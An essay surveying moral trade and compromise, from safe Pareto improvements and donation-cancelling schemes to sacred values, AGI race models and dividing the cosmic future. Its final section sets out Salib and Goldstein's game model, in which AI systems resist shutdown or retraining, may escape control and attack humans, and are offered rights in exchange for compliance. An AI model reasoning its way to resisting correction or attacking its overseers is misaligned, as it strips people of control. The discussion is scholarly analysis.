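A surrogate goal could also attract additional threats. In the example with 120 points, a threat is worth making if it fails less than 60% of the time. If the threatener lost nothing when a threat failed, it would be worth making at failure rates of up to 69%. The surrogate goal should therefore be chosen so that the threatener loses only slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat than by carrying out the original. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties will often not know exactly how attractive each threat is. If Bob makes the plates too unattractive a target, Alice will keep threatening the animals, but if he makes them too attractive, she may make threats she otherwise wouldn't.

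Rivals may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. And an arrangement that is better than the default isn't necessarily a party's best option. Aliceland might do even better by publicly committing to demand the desert before Bobbesia can make its own commitment.

### Selling the risk of a clash

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes an arrangement in which the players don't have to pretend that a harmless clash is a disaster. Suppose two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The two players' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the one where both dare.

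The players write down their choices instead of acting on them. They commit in advance to both swerve in reality, then make payments that leave each with what the written choices would have produced. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, so their total must fall from 6 to −18. They pay the difference of 24 to whoever holds a security that they sold beforehand. A buyer who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six would value the security at 24/36, or two thirds of a point. If the players sell it at that price and share the proceeds, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

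Each player still loses heavily if both dare, so neither has a reason to become more aggressive. The scheme requires a way to transfer utility without loss, which may not exist when the parties care about different things. It also works only if the players make no earlier commitments that would raise the price, the buyer cannot influence their choices, and the price does not change what the players expect of each other.

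Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several simpler methods on randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other greatly increased how often a safe Pareto improvement existed. It also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

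## Will people accept such compromises, and which should they refuse?

Campaigns for and against gun control spend much of their money offsetting each other. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested that opposing charities in such disputes cancel part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to developing countries. Tomasik quotes this proposal and wonders why nothing like it has become common. It looks like an easy case for compromise, since each side risks only some donations and neither could destroy the other by cheating.

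In an example from Ord, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, both to influence the same bill. If they give the money to Oxfam instead, the balance between the campaigns stays the same and Oxfam gets $2,000. They don't need equal budgets. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each give $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could give his other $9,000 to gun control.

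### Attempts to cancel donations

Before the 2012 US presidential election, the law professor Eric Zolt co-founded a company called Repledge to offer this exchange to political donors. He described it to reporters as "Match.com for political opposites". Supporters would pledge money to a candidate, and the site would send matched amounts to charity and any surplus to the candidate with more pledges. In an example reported by Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), if Barack Obama's supporters pledged $60,000 and Mitt Romney's pledged $50,000, charities would receive $100,000 and Obama's campaign would receive $10,000.

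The company asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, whether this was legal. One draft opinion (FEC 2012) concluded that Repledge would break the ban on corporations facilitating political contributions. A rival draft (FEC 2012) would have allowed the plan. According to Ord, the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before arranging any exchanges.

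The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) approved a Repledge plan for the 2016 election, but the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc reports in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that the platform never ran because it lacked funds. Its founder put the cost at about $2 million, mostly for a system to process credit cards. Repledge therefore never found out whether donors wanted the deal.

A later project called Pact did approach donors. Eric Neyman's *Status update* reports that Pact sent about 2,000 emails to people who had given to campaigns. Five answered the survey, all of them Democrats, and three said they were interested. Pact needed about one recipient in 400 to be interested and willing to hear from it again, but only one in 2,000 was. Only about 12% opened the emails, so most of the non-replies are not evidence of what donors thought of the deal. The campaign consultants Pact spoke to expected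 trust to be a major obstacle, because donors would worry that an unknown platform might steal their money.

Some people have been willing to trade political support with strangers. In the 2000 and 2004 elections, websites let Americans in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Ord reports that thousands of people posted offers. But these voters were closer to allies than opponents, since both preferred either Gore or Nader to George W. Bush.

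### Why donors might refuse

Tomasik suggests several reasons why opponents don't cancel their donations. Each side may be overconfident about its own campaign, or one campaign may really be more effective. The campaigns may also do different kinds of work, so donations to them don't fully offset each other.

All of these can be tested with the same calculation. Suppose a donor counts the good done by $1 to their own campaign as 1. Let k be the harm they think $1 does when it goes to the other campaign, and c the good they think it does when it goes to the charity. Without a deal, the two dollars together are worth 1 − k to the donor. With a deal, they are worth 2c. The donor should agree if

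2c > 1 − k

If two opposing campaigns are equally effective (k = 1), their donors should agree to give to any charity that does some good instead. Ord considers donors who each think their own campaign is twice as effective as the other (k = 0.5). They should agree if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at the charity as at their own campaign.

The effect is similar when opposing donations only partly cancel out. Tomasik notes that Planned Parenthood provides many services besides lobbying for abortion rights. The deal sends two dollars to the charity for every dollar a donor gives up. A donor who thinks an opposing dollar undoes 60% of the good their own dollar does should therefore agree only if the charity is more than a fifth as good as Planned Parenthood. Even a donor who thinks the opposing campaign achieves nothing should agree if the charity is more than half as good as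 Planned Parenthood.

These explanations therefore work only for donors who rate the charity far below their cause, as many committed donors may. If the campaigns clearly differ in effectiveness, the two sides could also cancel unequal amounts. Ord imagines a market where a donor offers to cancel each dollar against 80 cents from the other side. Tomasik suspects that the less effective side would not want to admit its weakness by accepting such a rate.

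Tomasik's last explanation is that people donate to show which side they are on. A donation to Oxfam does not show this, even if it leaves the campaigns equally balanced. Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, found that such loyalties can outweigh results. In an experiment with real consequences, people preferred taking more than three times as much money from their own group to supporting an opposing group, even though they thought their own group used money more effectively. They felt that helping the opponents fit their values less well than harming their own side.

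This supports the idea that donors care about what a gift expresses, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to cancel donations. Cancelling takes money from both campaigns without requiring anyone to fund their opponents, which may appeal to people who find it easier to withhold money from their own side than to help the other. The aversion to helping the other side may also apply only to groups as a whole. *Individuals benefit individual out-group members rather than harm in-group members* (Kasper, Böhm and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite preference when the recipients are individuals.

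A matching platform also attracts people who care more about the charity than the election. In an example from the FEC's opinion, one candidate's supporters pledge $1,000 and the other's pledge $400. The charity receives all of the $400 and 40% of each pledge made by the leading candidate's supporters. Someone who wants to help the charity should pledge to the candidate who is behind, because the charity will then receive their money and an equal sum that would otherwise have gone to the leading candidate.

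The leading candidate's supporters then lose campaign money without reducing the opponent's. One of Neyman's readers said they would use the platform this way. Neyman replied that the platform could send half of every pledge to the chosen candidate regardless of matching, but this would reduce what the charities receive.

### What people say they would accept

Pelc asked Americans directly whether they would cancel donations. His first survey had 2,244 participants, recruited to fill quotas for party, sex and age. Participants imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that Taylor planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. A friend suggested that both give the money instead to a charity, which the participant had chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organisation. Some participants considered donations to the Democrats and Republicans, and others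 to groups for and against abortion rights.

About 86% accepted the deal over party donations and 73% accepted it over abortion. Pelc then made the offer less attractive by replacing the charity of the participant's choice with a programme to conserve public parks. On 1–4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, he surveyed 2,139 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and about 83% still accepted.

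Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78% versus 88%). It made almost no difference whether the other person was a moderate or a strong partisan. In both surveys atheists seemed more willing than believers, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second. The more religion mattered to believers, the less willing they were.

The evidence about moral outlook is weaker. Pelc's first survey found only weak evidence that consequentialists are more open to these deals, and his second found no effect of moral outlook. The first survey also found no link with left–right ideology. His introduction nonetheless describes consequentialists as significantly more open and conservatives as less open.

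In the first survey, Pelc also asked for the main reason someone might hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

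Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. This is clear for party donations but less clear for abortion, where 29% gave one of the two moral reasons and 37% one of the two practical ones. Overconfidence and unequal effectiveness, which Tomasik puts near the top of his list, were the main concern of only about one person in eight.

Distrust may also explain why strong partisans were more reluctant. In Pelc's model, a dollar is worth γ to a partisan if it goes to their own party, −γ if it goes to the other party and α if it goes to the charity. If both people donate $100 to their parties, the result is worth 0 to each. If both redirect the money to the charity, the result is worth 200α to each, however strongly they feel about politics. If only one redirects, the result is worth 100α − 100γ to that person, which is lower the more they care about their party.

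Suppose α is 0.25. The deal is worth 50 if both sides keep it. A partisan with γ = 1 loses 75 if the other side cheats, and should accept if the chance of cheating is below 40%. A partisan with γ = 3 loses 275 and should accept only if that chance is below about 15%.

Partisans may also trust each other less than they should. In a national survey, more than 600 Democrats and Republicans gave their views on six basic moral wrongs, and people thought that many in the opposing party approved of obvious wrongs. Researchers writing in Scientific American call this a misperception.

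The high acceptance rates in Pelc's surveys probably overstate how many people would take part in a real exchange. The $100 was imaginary, participants did not have to trust a platform with a credit card, and most people never donate to campaigns. Still, his results suggest that the idea doesn't repel most partisans. In an abstract for a retitled version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc adds that such trades may increase political tolerance, but in the earlier draft this effect was not statistically significant.

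Before offering the deal, Pelc told some participants that members of Congress often trade votes to pass each other's bills. He expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept it. The effect was stronger among people who judged acts by duties and rules, and absent among consequentialists. Pelc suggests that the comparison with vote trading made people see the deal as selling their principles.

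### Sacred values

The philosopher Kevin Vallier argues in TribLive that economic disputes are easier to settle than moral ones. People who disagree about taxes could average their preferred rates, but compromise on a moral issue looks like weakness and defeat. Psychologists call something a "sacred value" when people refuse to weigh it against money or other ordinary goods.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs a sacred value against money (*The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, 2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a child's life-saving operation or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They judged him more harshly if he thought for a long time, even if he then chose to save the child. But if he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the choice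 between a child and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two children a tragic one.

People who had considered taboo trade-offs also became more willing to volunteer for causes that defended the threatened value. Tetlock calls this moral cleansing. Pelc thinks something similar may have happened when he mentioned vote trading.

*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested such reactions in a violent conflict by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant judged a hypothetical peace deal that required their own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return to homes in Israel. About half of the settlers and students, and roughly four in five refugees, regarded the issue as sacred.

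Some participants saw only the basic deal. Others saw the deal with an added material benefit, such as large payments from abroad. A third group read that the other side would also give up something it held sacred. Among people who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the other side's sacrifice reduced both. Material offers did not have this effect on the other participants.

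Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis (2007) describe similar reactions from political leaders in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution*. A senior Hamas leader rejected peace in return for aid, but said that an Israeli apology for the Palestinians' losses in 1948 would be a start, but not enough. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said he might respond if Palestinians recognized Israel's legitimacy and showed that they meant it. Both men also wanted practical changes, so a symbolic concession might open negotiations without settling them.

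These results challenge the assumption in earlier examples that adding a side payment to a deal makes it at least as good for the person who receives the money. A settler may see giving up land for peace as a painful sacrifice and giving it up for money as a sale, and so value the two deals differently even though he gives up the same land. There may still be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, but they may not find it if they try to buy each other's consent. Ord suggests that people might feel less anxious about moral trades if they used a special currency that could buy only moral services.

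The evidence has limits. The peace deals were hypothetical, and survey respondents can be told that the other side has made a sacrifice, whereas a real negotiator would have to judge whether it was sincere. Later research found that material offers also backfired among the minority of Iranians who saw their country's nuclear programme as sacred, but it involved several of the same researchers, so it is not fully independent evidence.

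People may also hold their values less absolutely than they claim. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people often relaxed such values after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. A negotiator can also call an issue sacred to get better terms. In a study by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2009), sacred issues led to more failed negotiations only when both sides had good alternatives to an agreement. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment in which financial interests often outweighed Americans' commitment to democratic norms.

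### Rotten compromises

Some deals may be wrong even if both parties want them. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that treats people with cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should often give up some justice for peace, but should never make a rotten compromise, whatever it would achieve.

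One of his examples is the compromise over slavery in the US Constitution of 1787. It counted three fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which gave the slaveholding states more power, and it required free states to return people who escaped. Northern and southern delegates both preferred this bargain to having no union, but the enslaved people it affected took no part in the negotiations.

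Margalit can accept that the delegates gained and still object that their gain could not justify the agreement. Bargaining theory cannot answer this objection by itself, because it compares outcomes only from the point of view of the parties who are bargaining. In his reassurance about harm to outsiders, Ord assumed that people of all moral views would take part in such trades, but enslaved people were excluded from political bargaining.

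A defender of the Constitution could argue that refusing the bargain would not have freed anyone. The southern states might have formed their own country, where slavery could have lasted longer. This is a better answer than pointing to the delegates' gains because it is about the victims' interests. But it depends on a guess about what would have happened, and the defender also has to count the harm the agreement did by helping slaveholders keep power and recover people who had escaped.

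A deal with slaveholders could also help end slavery. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free about 800,000 enslaved people in its colonies and to pay their owners £20 million. It also forced most of the freed people to keep working for their former owners for several years. The payment rewarded people who had done a terrible wrong and gave the victims nothing. Yet the agreement was meant to end an inhuman regime, so it need not count as rotten under Margalit's definition.

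Margalit's rule is hardest to accept when a deal would preserve a cruel regime but make it less cruel. For example, a government might offer to release half its political prisoners if other countries lifted sanctions that threatened its survival. Refusing might leave every prisoner in jail without bringing the government down. Margalit's absolute ban would forbid the deal if it kept the regime in power, but someone who judged only by the results for the prisoners might accept it.

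Margalit also thinks it can matter who the other party is. He regards the 1938 Munich Agreement, which let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, as rotten mainly because Britain and France made it with Hitler. In his view, Hitler's denial that all human beings belong to one moral community was an attack on morality itself. In a bargaining model, the test is instead whether the agreement gave Britain and France more than they could expect from fighting. Munich could fail that test too, because Hitler did not keep his word.

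### Integrity

A deal can also require people to act against the commitments they have built their lives around. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, someone else will take it and pursue the research more eagerly. The result seems better if George accepts, but Williams thinks deciding on that basis treats George's deepest commitments as just one more set of preferences to weigh against everyone else's.

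Someone who objects to taking part in a compromise may be denying that they gain from it, because they care so much about not taking part that the deal is worse for them than fighting. If a welfarist would score the deal with the ecologists at 60 but loses 15 points by having to help maintain the remaining habitats, the deal is worth 45 to them, less than the 50 they expect from the contest. Or the person may believe that taking part is wrong even if they prefer the result, in which case they deny that the gain is enough reason to accept the deal.

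Martin Benjamin, in *Splitting the Difference* (1990), argues that compromise can sometimes preserve a person's integrity. Most people care about more than winning a particular dispute. They may also value living peacefully with those who disagree, and recognise that they could be mistaken. If so, they can support a compromise without giving up their original view. But this argument does not apply to a person whose strongest commitment is never to take part in an act the compromise requires.

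Pelc describes a related objection to moral trade. A supporter of abortion rights may want opponents to accept the principle, not just change their behaviour in return for something. Ord replies that even if an act done for the wrong reasons has less moral worth, the people it helps are still better off. Societies already deter murder with the threat of prison instead of relying only on respect for life. Ord also cites Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by acting virtuously, so someone who gives up meat as part of a deal may come to care about animals.

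### Making an evil aim respectable

Negotiating with a group can suggest that its aims are a legitimate basis for bargaining. Some British abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because payment seemed to imply that people could be property.

Someone who objects that a deal will help the other group gain power by giving it recognition is claiming that the deal is a loss once its later effects are counted. Suppose two equally strong movements compete in two successive elections, and each values a victory at 100 points and a defeat at 0. If they compete in both, each can expect a total of 100 points. A deal before the first election would give one movement 60 points for that election, but it would also make its opponent look respectable and reduce the movement's chance of winning the second from 50% to 35%. The movement could then expect only 95 points in total, so it should refuse.

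In *Bargaining with the Devil* (2010), the negotiation scholar Robert Mnookin weighs such effects in real conflicts. He defends Winston Churchill's decision in May 1940 not to explore peace terms with Hitler. Britain was unlikely to get terms it could trust, and news of the talks could have weakened the public's will to fight. Mnookin also defends Nelson Mandela's decision to begin talks with South Africa's apartheid government from prison. Mandela negotiated without accepting white minority rule, and the talks led to the 1994 elections, in which all adults could vote.

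A person might still refuse a bargain that would benefit them and do nothing to strengthen the other side, because they think some aims should never receive a share of what is at stake. A supporter of compromise can answer that making a concession does not require approving of the other side's aims, just as paying a kidnapper does not mean approving of kidnapping. But a ransom can encourage further kidnappings even if the payer disapproves of them, so the concern about future effects remains.

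## Does the argument hold when the prize is the whole long-run future?

In Tomasik's example, ecologists and welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the winner can impose its values on everything it will ever reach. The size of that prize doesn't change the arithmetic of the deal worth 60 to each side, because each side still scores total victory at 100. But it does affect how much a small share is worth and whether anyone could make the winner keep to the deal.

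### Modest wants and unlimited ones

Some people would need very little of such a prize. Tomasik thinks keeping present-day humans alive would use almost none of the resources available on a cosmic scale, so people who mainly want humanity to survive could give up nearly all the resources and still get nearly everything they want. The same is true of the egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. Negotiating with every such egoist separately would take a lot of effort, so Tomasik suggests that they band together, as people do in a group insurance plan.

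Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people hold common-sense moral views and would be almost completely satisfied with a familiar kind of utopia. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and value each further galaxy as much as the last. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups then have a future close to the best they could hope for.

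The utilitarians give up very little. By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, and the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains it, has about 200 trillion. Even if the utilitarians could reach only that supercluster, they would lose at most 0.2% of the supercluster's stars by giving up the Milky Way.

The majority's consent depends on its power as well as its tastes. If the utilitarians had a 1% chance of winning a contest, the majority would expect 99 points from it, and would accept the Milky Way alone only if that were worth at least 99 points to it. The majority may also care what happens outside the Milky Way. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to be right, provided that the rest of the future avoids anything morally repugnant. To satisfy such a person, the utilitarians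 might have to rule out some uses of their galaxies.

Two groups with linear values can't make this trade, because each always wants more galaxies. Few people today want unlimited amounts of anything, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect linear values to become more common. People who are millions of times richer will have satisfied most of their ordinary wants and will spend the rest of their wealth on wants that have no limit. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI may also lead more people to adopt linear values.

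These wants need not be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Two rivals might each want to own more galaxy-sized artworks than the other, and would then have nothing to trade on that point. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that wealth makes people much more generous. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, but give away only about $50 billion.

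Patient groups may gain influence too, because they save more. If two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, but only one reinvests its earnings, it will be about 130 times as rich as the other after a century. But patient people can be selfish or mistaken, and the most important decisions may come before their savings have had time to grow.

Linear wants matter more as resources grow, so the timing of a bargain is important. Suppose someone values their first 100 units of resources at 1,000 in total and every further unit at 1. If the parties are bargaining over 1,000 units, the first 100 give this person more than half the value of having everything. If they are bargaining over a million units, the first 100 give only about 0.1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about people who are already rich when the bargaining starts and have only linear wants left. Bargaining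 early could therefore satisfy more people, but it could also fix the future before they have thought carefully about what they value.

### How good a future could trade produce?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask whether trade would lead to a "mostly-great future", one that achieves most of what is possible according to the correct moral view. They assume this view has some supporters with power, perhaps as few as one person in a million. Gaining from trade is much easier than reaching such a future. For example, if supporters of a linear view had a 0.1% chance of winning, a deal that doubled their expected score would raise it only from 0.1 to 0.2 out of 100.

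Each view's verdict depends on whether the view is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good the future could be. It also depends on how heavily the view weighs bad things, and on whether it adds good and bad into one total or counts them separately. The middle column below assumes that people use a small but significant fraction of all resources to carry out threats.

| Type of moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
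|---|---|---|
| Bounded, one total, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly-great future likely | Trade could achieve it |
| Bounded, one total, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Trade could achieve it |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Trade could achieve it |
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely without hybrid goods | Trade alone probably falls short |
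| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Trade alone probably falls short |

Counting good and bad things separately makes the value of a large future especially vulnerable. Suppose that good things can add at most 100 points and bad things can subtract at most 100. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could contain enough of both to reach both limits, and the total would then be zero. If there were no limit on how much bad things could subtract, the total would probably be negative.

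Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They also favour giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, which could make the future nearly ideal by the standards of many views at once.

How well the future goes on a linear view depends mostly on how much power the view's supporters have before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of the people with linear preferences, who would be competing for most of the galaxies. If only a few people held power, the correct view might have no supporter among them. Under majority rule, the majority could ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

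### The cost of racing

Linear parties have a stronger reason to compromise if the race could destroy the prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

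A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, so the loser of the race gets nothing.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

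s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1, and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
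|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These figures, calculated from the formulas in the paper, show that ignorance of capabilities can make a race safer. When all capabilities are public, the leading team needs only a large enough lead that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety further, so close races are the most dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the greatest risks. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

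Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects to reduce enmity. An agreement to share the prize would have the same effect. In the two-team race with μ = 1, suppose the teams agree that the winner will give the loser half. If each team's values are linear in its share, each gets 0.5 whoever wins, so neither has a reason to cut safety. Without the agreement, each team would expect only 0.25.

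A promise to share less equally also helps. If the winner keeps three quarters of the prize, linear teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and expect 0.375 each. Teams with square-root values take full precautions and expect about 0.68. The linear teams gain even though they don't mind risk, because sharing makes the race less likely to end in disaster.

Newer work considers whether the winner would want to race at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The payoff to the player who deploys first is

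L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Here V is the economic value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the other player, π is the probability that the AGI is aligned (pursues the goals its developers intended), D is the cost of a catastrophe, and I is the cost of the investment. Suppose V is 100, D is 200, and S and I are zero. If π is 50%, the player who deploys first expects a payoff of 50 − 100 = −50 and would do better if nobody deployed. With these values, deploying is worthwhile only if π is above two thirds.

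Fear of the other player can still start a race. If both suffer equally from a catastrophe, the player who goes first expects −50 and the player who comes second expects −100, so a player who is sure the other will deploy does better by going first. Tomasik calls the race for AGI a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it knew the other would hold back, but in this example each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

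*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states for superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. It argues that racing could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power, so states should prefer mutual restraint if they can verify it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, and that deterrence and cooperation can influence whether opponents race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

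These arguments are weaker the less danger the parties believe there is. With the figures above, a government that thought its AGI had a 90% chance of being aligned would expect 70 from deploying it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race, partly because they can't be sure of staying ahead. It also accepts that the contest may not be winner-takes-all if several actors develop advanced AI at about the same time or if espionage spreads it.

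Verification may also increase the danger if the agreement later collapses. Inspectors who check that a rival is holding back could also learn how capable it is, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge often makes an unrestrained race more dangerous. But they also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Who holds the winner to its promise?

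A team that promised to share the prize could keep it after winning. Tomasik thinks this commitment problem urgently needs research. He points out that a race for AGI has many intermediate steps, such as each side expanding its resources, at which the parties can reward cooperation or retaliate against cheating.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful. They expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad", so that the parties would not need to trust each other, and could search at length for deals at very little cost. However, rivals may be racing to build the same AI that could enforce their contract. They would have to agree before it existed and ensure that whoever finished first built it to honour the agreement. A joint project could avoid this problem if each party could check what they were building.

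Distance would also slow negotiations. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. The most distant galaxies would need 55 million years to send digital copies of their representatives and another 55 million to receive the decisions. If the expansion of the universe left the galaxies in contact for a trillion years, they could hold about 10,000 rounds of talks, or fewer because the distances between them would grow. A congress for the Milky Way alone would need only about 100,000 years per round.

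The congress could send inspectors back to each galaxy, but the local rulers might destroy them and lie about it. Tomasik thinks a similar balance of factions in every galaxy might work better, because the factions could watch each other locally. This would fail if one faction eliminated the others in its galaxy, because their distant allies might never find out or might be unable to help.

He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the future is before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. The factions could each take a different region, or they could agree on a single compromise for every probe to carry. If every probe carried the same compromise, no faction would be tempted to colonise more than its share.

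Both plans assume that the AI systems running these settlements would keep their original goals for billions of years while they learned and changed. Tomasik doubts this would be easy. If settlements in isolated galaxies developed different values, their descendants might fight despite the agreement. An iron-clad contract has the same problem because it is only as reliable as the systems that enforce it.

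### Values that are better at growing

Parties might lose their shares even if they kept their goals. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose a long competition with other values. He expects AI to outcompete human workers at almost everything, but his main question is whether some values would have an advantage even if everyone had equally capable AI systems that faithfully pursued their goals.

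Some competition is wasteful for everyone. Groups racing to colonise space might each burn huge amounts of resources to stay ahead, even though they would all prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help such groups coordinate, since they all want to avoid the waste.

He is more worried about failures of what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. A utilitarian and a paperclip maker, for example, can gather resources the same way and differ only in what they finally do with them. If the assumption holds, neither has a competitive advantage.

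Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, whose followers care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. After reaching a galaxy, they might burn everything in it to get to the next one 1% faster. A group that wanted to live in the galaxy, or even turn it into paperclips, would not do that. If the two groups set out from the same place at the same time, the locust-like group would be 1% faster and reach every unclaimed galaxy first.

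Good values may have other handicaps. Their followers might refuse to lie or steal, need to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to reflect while others press ahead. Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts as an extreme case and that a particular rival might have its own handicaps.

He argues that nobody can agree with the locusts to avoid waste, because they want waste. But locusts who expected to lose a war might still accept a region to burn, and a patient group could offer them nearby resources now in return for distant ones later. The group would then have to keep the locusts inside their region. A division that matched each side's initial strength would offer little protection if one side could later outgrow the other.

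The outcome depends on whether a group can defend what it holds. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space. A commenter on his talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that they would, and so estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. A technology might also let a group with few resources destroy everything, which could require policing everywhere.

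Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. The parties to a compromise might then have to restrict which values their descendants could adopt. He warns that this control could become tyrannical or stop people from learning and experimenting. Unrestrained competition might also be less bleak than it sounds, because locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with intelligence.

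### Bargains between humans and AI systems

In most of these cases, AI is the prize or a tool. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat AI systems as a party with goals of their own. They assume that these systems can plan strategically and have some chance of escaping human control, but could not reliably overpower humanity. For simplicity, they model humans and AIs as two unified players.

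Under current law, AI systems are property. Their owners have an incentive to shut down or retrain any system whose goals differ from their own, and a system that foresees this has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the result with the following payoffs, with the AIs' payoffs listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
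| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Legal penalties would do little to deter the AIs, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

Salib and Goldstein then consider a right that protects AIs from the worst treatment, such as arbitrary deletion, but still lets humans make them work. If the AIs obey, they get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Oddly, humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs, because if humans stopped, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

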